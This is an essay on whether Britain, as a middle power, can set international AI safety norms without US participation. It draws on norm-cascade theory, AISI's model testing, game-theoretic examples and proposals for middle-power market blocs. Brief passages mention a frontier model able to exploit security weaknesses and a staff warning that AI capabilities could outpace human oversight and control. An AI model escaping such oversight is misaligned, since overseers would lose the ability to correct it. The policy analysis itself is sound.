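# Whether a middle power such as the UK can set international AI safety norms without US participation

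## What an international AI safety norm is, and what Britain brings to making one

An international AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how governments and companies should handle the dangers of advanced AI. For example, developers might be expected to check, before releasing a model, whether it would help someone build a weapon, or to tell the authorities when a model causes serious harm. Governments build these norms through summit declarations, company pledges, laws, treaties and the routine work of testing bodies, since there is no world legislature to impose them.

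American companies build most frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and Britain builds very few. Yet Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its government-run AI Security Institute (AISI, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute) tests frontier models. In December 2026 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, where it wants to secure an AI agreement called the Manchester Compact. The US government signed the Bletchley declaration but, under a new president, declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. How much Britain can get other states and companies to accept without the US has therefore become a practical question.

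### Norms, standards, commitments and treaties

Political scientists generally define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, as Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) do in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. What is proper for an army medic or a liberal democracy need not be proper for anyone else. Norms differ from other rules in carrying a sense of "ought". People who break a norm meet disapproval or feel that they have to explain themselves, and their explanations are often the best evidence that the norm exists. In the 1990s, for example, US officials kept justifying their land mines in South Korea, which they would have had no need to do without an emerging norm against mines.

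The clearest candidate for a norm in frontier AI is pre-release testing, the expectation that outside evaluators examine a model before the public can use it. No British statute requires it, but AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models (Reuters, 2026, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*).

A norm can be unwritten, or it can be set out in a document such as a technical standard or a voluntary commitment. A technical standard specifies how to do something in enough detail that an auditor can check the work. ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies published in December 2023, does this for how an organisation manages its AI systems, but it does not specify which models are too dangerous to release. A voluntary commitment is a public promise without legal force. The main AI example is the Frontier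 AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do if its models reach them.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The AI example is the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American, the other six were high-income countries, and none were from Africa or South Asia.

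Treaties should not automatically rank above the other forms, since a treaty with vague duties may change less than a testing practice that every large developer follows. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision and found that sixteen addressed at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The careful definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where they have the least effect.

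### How norms spread, and whether this one needs the US

Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms as having a life cycle with a threshold. At the start, people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments one at a time. These people need a platform, such as a campaign group or an existing international organisation. Finnemore and Sikkink's model entrepreneur is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross.

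If enough states adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point. Governments then begin to adopt it without much pressure at home, because other governments praise or shame them and because their leaders want to belong and to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink call this stage a cascade. In the final stage, people follow the norm out of habit, and professional training does much to keep it in place. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example. A norm may never get this far. Many women's suffrage campaigners also campaigned for temperance, which never reached a tipping point.

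Surveying earlier studies, Finnemore and Sikkink observed that norms rarely tip before about a third of the world's states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to spread to twenty states, about a third of those then existing, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and by their count 124 had taken up the Ottawa treaty by December. They acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will.

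A third of the United Nations' 193 members is 64 or 65 states. A government with Britain's diplomatic reach could probably get that many to sign a sufficiently mild AI declaration, but none of them might have a frontier developer on its territory. Finnemore and Sikkink's second condition, which concerns who adopts the norm, therefore matters more here than the number of signatories.

They argue that some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot fully achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because they made them, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. Their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may well have helped set off the cascade. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some critical states, but not all of them. The norm against land mines spread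 even though the United States, which had at first backed a ban, refused the treaty.

The US appears critical to frontier AI because it leads in both models and computing power, or compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 1 from the UK. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", and researchers pick the list by hand, so the frontier is probably narrower than these numbers suggest. Compute is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker that draws on customs records, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, wherever it was located, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

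On these figures the US is clearly critical to any norm about how developers build and release frontier models, and China arguably is too. The land mine precedent offers limited reassurance, because a country that clears its own mines protects its own farmers whatever the US does, while a developer's training decisions for a general-purpose model affect every country the model reaches. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and if it can, people can use the model to do so in any country it reaches.

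There are two reasons to think that not every AI norm needs American consent. First, many AI norms concern use, such as how a hospital buys a system or when a police force may rely on one. Britain can adopt those at home and persuade others to copy them, and the US is not critical to them in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Second, their theory is mostly about states, but frontier AI norms mostly concern the behaviour of companies. They mention in a footnote that campaigners sometimes bypass governments and press a firm directly, as happened with McDonald's foam packaging. If a handful of American developers adopt a testing norm, it will still achieve much of its purpose even if the White House is indifferent.

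The political scientist Petrova makes a bolder claim, based on the 1997 mine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China opposed both. She argues that norms can spread *because* great powers oppose them, when campaign groups and leading states work together to make that happen. The mechanism may well be real, but frontier AI differs from these weapons. Many armies used mines and cluster munitions, and each army that gave them up reduced the harm, whereas a few companies in two countries decide what a frontier model can do.

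### Stated, followed, checked, enforced

Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from changes in behaviour so that they can study how norms affect behaviour. Judging what Britain can achieve requires measuring that effect, and a norm can have four levels of strength.

A norm is *stated* when governments or companies announce it. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU declared that frontier AI developers have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring its safety, including through testing. A norm is *followed* when somebody acts on it. Meta, one of the Seoul signatories, published its safety framework in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit, the deadline the companies had accepted. A norm is *checked* when outsiders verify what a developer has done or built. In April 2026, AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and, Reuters reported, showed that it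 could exploit security weaknesses.

A norm is *enforced* when breaking it brings a penalty. The best example comes from outside AI. After the Gulf War, written rules on chemical and biological weapons let states coordinate near-universal sanctions on Iraq and intrusive inspections. Frontier AI has no comparable enforcement. The EU comes closest, with an AI Act that allows the European Commission to fine the makers of general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They also cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile even in Europe.

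The strengths do not always come in order. A company may follow a practice for years before any government puts it into words, and an evaluator can check a promise and find that the company broke it. Nearly every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions can now check but lacks the power to act on what it finds.

### Four ways to be without the United States

US participation here means participation by the federal government. It can be missing in the following ways, which do different damage.

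The US may not take part. It boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. US absence deprives a norm of American influence, but also removes the member most likely to weaken the text.

The US may attend a summit and not sign its statement, as in Paris. Britain is poorly placed to object, because it refused to sign the Paris statement too. A government that attends without signing keeps its influence over the wording and avoids the obligation, but it can also easily change its mind later.

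The United States may obstruct an AI safety norm. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought unfair to American technology firms. A state that would happily sign a norm the United States ignores may hesitate to sign one for which the United States will punish it, and the states that buy most of their AI from America have the most to lose.

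The federal government may instead stay out while other Americans take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's 2025 law SB 53 places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such participation can take a norm to "followed" and even to "checked" without a federal signature, but it lasts only as long as Washington allows it. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (July 2026) described how US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for a time, before officials partly lifted the restrictions.

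These conditions overlap and change. An administration can ignore a testing agreement in spring and object to it in autumn, so a norm that British ministers design for one condition also has to work under the others.

### Britain as a middle power

A middle power is a country with real diplomatic or technical weight that lacks the control over advanced AI that the US and China have. Scholars dispute the term, and some commentators think it useless. Seely (2026) complains in *Superpowers, great powers and also rans but which is Britain* that it covers both Japan, the fourth-largest economy, and New Zealand, the fifty-second. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power more narrowly, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy models through its market, its regional influence or its rules. Such a state has to govern AI products without being able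 to license or tax the companies that make them.

Britain is a middle power, though Google DeepMind's headquarters in London gives Parliament more influence over frontier research than, say, Canada has. But DeepMind belongs to Google's American parent, Alphabet, and Stanford HAI lists its models under Google when it counts by company. The British government has also adopted the term "middle power". In April 2026 Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins, 2026), a policy paper for Andy Burnham's new government, urged it to accept the limits of a mid-sized power and argued that rivalry between the US and China makes Britain more valuable as a "strategic middle power".

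University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* lists a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, a large diplomatic network and an advanced economy as British strengths. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, these make Britain a state that others notice, and its summits and the G20 presidency give it a platform. It also has AISI, whose staff have tested the models, which fewer states have. Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after the Mythos evaluation, and that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models. Professional habits spread this way, and Schwab and colleagues think this is the realistic role for middle powers, which cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories by acting alone but can build the practical arrangements around such treaties.

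The UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School researchers. Foreign cloud providers operate nearly all the rest of the UK's capacity. If the world total is near the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI reports (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement), 0.1% is roughly 17,000 chips. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the two sources may not share a baseline. Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers, warned that if the foreign providers or their governments restricted access, servers in British data centres could become unusable.

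Few people expect Britain to develop frontier AI on its own. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) argued that the country cannot and should not race to train frontier models, because it lacks the money, land and energy, and should concentrate on using AI. The Oxford researchers would prefer Britain to develop advanced AI jointly with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on CERN or Airbus. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. Britain is attempting at least two of these at once. Kendall courted the middle powers and, in the same remarks, insisted that nothing in the plan should weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring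 relationship" with the United States.

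## The case for Britain as convener and expert tester

Many British ministers and analysts see courting the middle powers while staying close to Washington as the country's main asset, though it can look like indecision. In their view, Britain is useful because it is on good terms with nearly everybody and its officials understand frontier models better than most governments' do. They argue that Britain can propose a common way of handling AI risks without having power over American companies, and that others will adopt it because they gain from having one.

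Three governments have made versions of this case. The Conservative prime minister Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, recalled critics saying that he should not invite China to Bletchley, or that China would never agree to anything. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought Britain well placed "to serve as a bridge between Washington and Beijing". Under Labour, Kendall spoke of setting standards with the middle powers. Her party's next prime minister, Burnham (2026), claimed in *PM speech at UNGA* that Britain had "a unique position as an honest broker". He cited its alliance with America, its ties to the EU, China, India and Brazil, and its membership of the Security Council, the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact. He wanted to use them to agree "a single set of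 global principles and standards" for frontier AI.

An honest broker has to be acceptable to both sides, but in the same speech Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, thinks the government wants to stay in step with Washington partly to protect AISI's special access to American models, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Beijing could reasonably question Britain's neutrality. The case for Britain therefore depends heavily on its expertise in testing.

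### From a trusted tester to a common standard

The argument is that governments lack reliable knowledge of what frontier models can do, and that a public tester they trust can supply it. If that tester shares its methods, those methods become the default, and states and companies then adopt them because a common approach is useful.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) said that only the developers were testing the safety of their models. He said they did not always understand what the models might become able to do, and had an incentive to build the best ones quickest. He declined to rush into regulation because nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand. Governments now also want a judgement of the models that comes neither from the companies that built them nor from secret American testing, according to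 *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis. If AISI publishes its evaluations, officials in countries such as Brazil and Kenya can read them, which they cannot do with classified American benchmarks.

AISI was meant to fill this gap. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said its mission was to "prevent surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint gives two reasons to trust it. AISI has no commercial conflict of interest, and its annual budget is about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the columnist that there should be a range of evaluators and that AISI "would be a good candidate". A government tester also has access to national security information, which private testers usually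 lack. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, treat AISI as the anchor of British influence and note that Anthropic gave no other body outside the US early access to Mythos.

Companies and Washington trust AISI, but other governments may not. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. That membership gives China little reason to trust AISI. Bradley can still imagine Britain passing on a warning to China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

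AISI publishes its testing methods on Inspect, its open-source evaluation platform, to make them the default and let other institutes run the same tests without inventing their own. Britain also chairs the international network of AI institutes, which began in 2024 with ten members including the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since created institutes too. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, promised best practice on evaluation, which was due at the network's July meeting. IBTimes UK, in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, expected AISI to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 met in Miami. Britain has also tried to shape international understanding of the underlying science by convening the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote with an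 advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments. Sunak modelled the report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

The argument is weakest on whether companies and other governments would adopt British methods. Companies would save money by facing one set of tests, and governments without an institute could borrow British expertise instead of building their own. Kendall reported foreign interest in AISI, but that falls short of other countries using its methods. Bradley, whom CEPA quotes in support of AISI, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

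### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

Whether states will adopt a voluntary standard depends on the kind of problem it solves. Game theorists distinguish two kinds. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from having a common standard, and the difficulty is agreeing on which one. In a cooperation problem, everyone would be better off if all followed a rule, but each does even better by breaking it while the others comply.

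Suppose Britain and Japan must each choose a method for testing models. AISI has developed method A, and Japan has developed method B. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, with Britain's first.

| | Japan uses A | Japan uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain uses A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Britain uses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Each country would prefer that both use its own method, but it would rather adopt the other's than have a mismatch, in which companies face two sets of tests and nobody can compare the results. Once both use A, Japan would drop from 3 to 1 by leaving, so the agreement needs no enforcement. But each country needs a reason to expect the other to choose A. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out enough that everyone expects everyone else to pick it. A summit can create a focal point, and so can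 a well-written manual published before competing ones.

The payoffs also determine how confident Japan must be that Britain will use A. Let *p* be Japan's estimate of that probability. If Japan uses A, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. If it uses B, its expected payoff is 1*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. Method A is the better choice when *p* is above 0.6. Britain therefore has to convince Japan that others will probably use A, but not that A is the superior method. With many countries in the game, each adopter makes the next one more confident, much as in the cascades that Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

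Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to limit development of their most powerful models or race ahead. The American payoff is listed first.

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, if China limits, the US gets 4 by racing and 3 by limiting. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting. Racing is better for the US either way, and the same holds for China, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A focal point does not help, because both governments already know which outcome is best for them jointly and still have a reason to cheat.

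A penalty for breaking the limit can change that. Suppose the penalty lowers a country's payoff by *f*, and inspectors catch a violation with probability *q*. Racing is then worth 4 − *qf* against a country that limits and 1 − *qf* against one that races. Limiting is the better choice in both cases when *qf* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, for example, inspectors have to catch more than half of the violations. Two countries that expect to deal with each other for years can enforce the limit without a court by each threatening to resume racing if the other cheats, but the threat works only if they can detect the cheating.

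### Sorting the AI safety questions

Choosing test methods is mostly a coordination problem. CEPA lists a G7 safety project under Japanese leadership, the EU's AI Act, the US Commerce Department's evaluations, a classified American benchmarking process and principles from a UN scientific panel, and warns that companies could face a confusing patchwork. A shared British method would spare them some of that confusion. Developers' interests conflict over the pass mark, however. A strict threshold can delay a release, so every developer would like its rivals to face a stricter one than it does.

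American absence does limited harm to agreement on methods, because the other countries still gain by matching one another. But the US could become the focal point instead of Britain. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led standard-setting forum, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported a US standards body. American companies would probably follow a method that their own government preferred. Britain would then lose its leadership but still achieve its purpose, since any common method is better than several incompatible ones. Active American obstruction would do more damage. If a tariff threat reduced Japan's payoff for matching Britain on method A from 3 to 0, Japan would do better to keep its own method and receive 1.

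Incident reporting belongs partly to each kind. Governments all gain from agreeing what counts as a serious incident, whom a company should tell and how quickly. Getting companies to report is harder, because a company that does so risks embarrassment and legal trouble while its competitors learn from its mistake without taking those risks. According to the Bloomberg columnist, OpenAI wants to report its models' misbehaviour to the US federal government and has said it would propose a mechanism. This could mean that reporting harms a company less than it seems to, or that OpenAI would like its competitors to have to report as well. The British government does not seem to think that agreeing on definitions and procedures is enough. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the government is considering legislation to make serious incident reporting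 mandatory.

Pre-release testing raises a similar difficulty, since a developer that waits for AISI's results may fall behind one that does not. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to give AISI pre-release access to its latest model. British officials have told companies that they expect full visibility over new models and, LBC reports, have threatened to legislate. Since ministers are threatening penalties, they evidently do not believe that companies will grant access just because AISI's testing is useful.

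Limits on development are almost entirely a cooperation problem. Kendall described the payoffs when she rejected calls to pause AI, saying that if Britain stopped, the technology would be "exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". Britain would then be the country in the second table that gets 0 because it limits development while the other races. President Trump has similarly objected that a slowdown could let China gain.

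### What testing can do for the harder questions

The main objection to the British case is that the most important questions are cooperation problems, which convening and expertise do not solve. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported a warning from AISI's own staff, in a letter that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee in November 2026. The staff said that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained highly uncertain. Better test methods would let governments see this happening but would not give any developer a reason to slow down. CEPA, which admires AISI, accepts that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), which is also sympathetic, makes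 British leadership on global guardrails conditional on having the US and China on board.

Defenders of the British approach can answer that penalties are useless without detection. In the example above, better testing raises *q*, so a smaller penalty is enough. Inspection methods that governments agree on now would therefore be valuable if the US and China ever negotiated limits. Both might accept British expertise more easily because Britain is not racing against them, although its Five Eyes membership counts against it with China.

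A more ambitious answer is that knowledge can change the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a country does best by racing alone. If American and Chinese officials came to believe that racing ahead carried a serious risk of losing control of their own models, the payoff for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2. Limiting would then be the best response to a rival that limits, since 3 is more than 2, though racing would remain the best response to one that races. With these numbers, each side would choose to limit if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do the same. The two sides would still need confidence in each other, which a trusted convener and tester can help build. Sunak's first aim at Bletchley, a shared understanding of the risks, makes most sense on this reading.

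There is little evidence so far that expert testing can persuade reluctant governments to cooperate. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, and he told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control the technology. AISI's uncertainty also makes it easy for a government that wants to race to doubt the danger. Sunak's chosen model, the IPCC, is not encouraging either. Governments have had its shared science for decades, yet the European Council on Foreign Relations' paper on British foreign policy, *Middle powerhouse*, describes their cooperation on climate change as insufficient to deal with the warming.

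That leaves the penalty. The Bloomberg columnist wants Britain to give AISI "more teeth", because there is little point in monitoring a dangerous technology if nobody can stop a company from building it. Parliament could do this for models sold in Britain. But losing British customers would hurt a leading developer far less than falling behind its rivals, and British customers would lose the model. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* instead proposes building leverage by making Britain's continued access to frontier AI valuable to both Washington and the laboratories. That would protect Britain's own supply, but it would not make racing less attractive to the companies. A penalty large enough to do that would have to come from a much bigger market than Britain's.

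## The case for a bloc of middle powers that uses its market

Like Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and South Korea depend on AI that foreign companies build, and none of them could do much alone to change how those companies work. Advocates of a middle-power bloc think these countries and the EU could do so by combining their markets and refusing to admit models that have skipped certain tests.

### From Davos to a market condition

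Carney (2026) made the political argument for a bloc in *Davos 2026*, a speech he gave to the World Economic Forum in January as Canada's prime minister. He said that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that a country bargaining alone with one of them accepts what it is offered. He also said that smaller countries "compete with each other to be the most accommodating".

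His alternative was "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. For example, Canada was forming buyers' clubs for critical minerals and trying to link the CPTPP with the EU in a trading bloc of 1.5 billion people. On AI he said only that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the largest cloud companies). He argued that countries earn the right to take principled stands by making themselves less vulnerable to retaliation.

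Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed such a bloc in an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They consider voluntary company promises inadequate and expect no meaningful regulation from the US. They therefore want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, EU members and others to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. These governments would also pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and run a common system for monitoring and reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want a joint agenda, including red lines for developers, ready for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

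The plan works by making it more profitable for a company to comply with safety tests than to leave the market. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of profit to its rivals by waiting for tests, and that it earns 4 from British customers and 30 from customers across the whole bloc. It would do better to leave Britain if Britain alone required the tests, but to comply if the whole bloc required them. It would also lose less by waiting if its rivals had to wait too.

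Compliance would probably also benefit people outside the bloc. Anton Leicht opposes this strategy but accepts its mechanism. He points out in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that developers cannot feasibly build wholly separate products for one market, so a condition for entering a vital market is in effect a rule about development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a tougher version, in which democracies would use "digital border measures" to keep out AI services that lack a safety certificate, and expects that companies would then compete on verified safety.

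Some developers might welcome the pressure. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said at Davos that they would prefer a slower pace, but that this would require international agreement. A condition on every seller in the bloc's market would partly meet that need. It would not slow a rival that sells only at home, or a developer that keeps its best model for its own research.

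### Rules, models or small coalitions

*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes a different kind of cooperation among middle powers, a club led by the EU to build AI. Members would share the cost of research into new approaches and open their computing facilities to one another. The EU is putting €20 billion into "gigafactories" for up to 100,000 advanced chips, and partners could pay to use them. Members could later offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems.

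ECFR would leave regulation until later because most middle powers are not interested in it. It cites Japan's innovation-focused law and India's light-touch approach as examples. LaForge and Orr name both countries as possible enforcers, but the laws the two governments have chosen support ECFR's view.

In *The Future of Multilateralism*, Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, favours small groups of the countries that matter most on a given problem. He gives the example of companies that make DNA to order. Roughly two-thirds of the 1,000 or so companies are in nine countries, so an agreement among those nine to screen orders would cover most of the trade. On AI, he suggests that several middle powers jointly back an open-source developer such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere. He thinks an AI treaty would be "virtually impossible" to enforce, since inspectors can count warheads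 but cannot know whether a government is running a secret AI programme. He would therefore settle for shared norms of responsible behaviour.

Hague's objection about enforcement is a good one against a treaty on secret state programmes, but it has much less force against LaForge and Orr's proposal, because a company that wants to sell a model has to show it to the buyer. His DNA example fits frontier AI badly, because a group of the countries where the leading developers work would consist of the US and China.

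In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy argues that no middle power can build everything itself. Liu proposes small coalitions of countries with complementary strengths in the supply chain. In optical components for AI chips, for example, France's Soitec specialises in the base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor in wafers, and American and Swedish companies in lasers. No country can easily bully the others when each supplies something the rest need. Liu would also let members keep different rules as long as the rules achieved equivalent safety, so the bloc would not have to agree on a single law.

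These plans compete for money and ministers' time, but a bloc that writes rules would benefit from one that builds models. Members with an adequate model of their own would lose less by refusing an American one, which would partly meet Carney's condition about vulnerability. However, a government that owns a share in a developer may become less keen on strict tests.

### Why voluntary clubs stay small

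Any bloc has to give its members a reason to bear costs they could leave to others. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus explains that a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. Each government therefore has a reason to let the others do the cutting, which economists call free-riding.

In Nordhaus's simplified model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. If a tonne does $50 of damage, a country with a tenth of world output charges $5. Ten such countries would each charge $5, although the efficient price for them together is $50. Using countries' actual sizes, he estimates that the average price would be about 12% of the efficient one.

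An agreement becomes harder to hold together as it grows, because each new member raises the price that the group should charge, and so increases the reward for leaving while the others carry on. With identical countries, Nordhaus finds that only coalitions of two or three are stable, which he calls the small coalition paradox. The ten countries would end up in five pairs, each charging $10.

His solution is a uniform tariff on everything outsiders sell to members, whether or not it relates to the climate. A small tariff may be enough. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports that in his modelling a 3% tariff gave non-members a strong incentive to join a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne.

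The same logic applies to AI testing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten equal countries could each impose a testing rule, at a cost of 3 to itself and a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten do so, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. But a country that drops out gets 9, because it keeps the benefit of the other nine rules without the cost. If *k* other countries have the rule, a country gets *k* − 2 by joining them and *k* by staying out, so every country stays out and all get 0.

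If each member now imposes a penalty of 0.4 on every outsider, staying out is worth 0.6*k*, so joining is better when *k* is more than 5. Once six countries have joined, the other four gain by following, but a club of five falls apart. A bloc that grows one cautious member at a time may therefore never reach the size at which the penalty works. Nordhaus recommends designing the rules and the penalty first and then inviting countries to join, as the founders of the International Monetary Fund did.

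### What would play the part of the tariff

LaForge and Orr's market condition resembles Nordhaus's tariff, except that it applies to companies rather than countries. If Japan stayed out of the bloc, American developers would still test their models so they could sell to its members. Japanese users would get the safer models, and their government would have avoided a quarrel with Washington. Even if the condition got developers to test their models, every government could still be tempted to let the others impose it.

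A club needs a benefit it can reserve for members. Nordhaus lists four requirements: a shared benefit, a deal that leaves each member better off, a way to exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to members, and a membership that nobody wants to leave. The pooled institutes could supply the benefit, since members could keep test results and testing facilities to themselves. But withholding a warning about a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of a safety club, and an unprepared outsider could endanger the members too. ECFR's shared computing power is a better candidate because members can deny it to outsiders without making anyone less safe.

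A harder requirement is that the bloc can act without doing itself much harm. The Niskanen Center notes that tariffs hurt the economies that impose them, but although a tariff makes imports more expensive, the goods still arrive. A country that bars a frontier model loses access to it. How much that hurts depends on what *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones. When the gap is small, a bloc can refuse an untested model and use something nearly as good. When it is large, refusing does more harm, and the leading models are also most likely to have dangerous abilities that others lack.

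Winter-Levy advises countries in that situation to hold a position in the supply chain that the US cannot do without. The usual example is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines for producing advanced chips. However, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to threaten its suppliers only once before they find alternatives. Liu recalls that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, the Koreans began developing their own.

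A fine or levy on untested models might come closer to Nordhaus's idea than a ban, since members could keep using the models while the developer paid for skipping the tests. A rich developer might choose to pay, so the bloc would have to set the charge above what the developer gains by releasing a model untested.

### Whether the members would hold together

Middle powers disagree about much more than AI. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) describes them as "a heterogeneous bunch" and expects shifting groups of countries rather than a united front. Their concerns about AI also differ. According to Stanford FSI, debates in many of these countries centre on dependence, market concentration and foreign companies extracting local value, while catastrophic risks often seem remote.

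Advocates can reply that governments can support the same rule for different reasons. A government that resents its dependence on American companies may want independent audits as much as one that fears biological weapons. Some cooperation would also require very little agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) discusses a Costa Rican suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with common terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. But these are mostly coordination problems, and agreeing on them would not show that the same governments would bar a popular product.

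The bloc also does not need every country to join. In the earlier example, it could lose two-thirds of its 30 in custom before the developer was indifferent between complying and leaving the market. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper, notes that a small club decides more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Having more members than the bloc needs also encourages countries to drop out, since each can assume the rest will manage without it.

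Washington could reward countries that defect with early access to models, chips or relief from tariffs. The cooperating countries would then compete to accommodate Washington, as Carney feared. Gideon Rachman thinks smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026).

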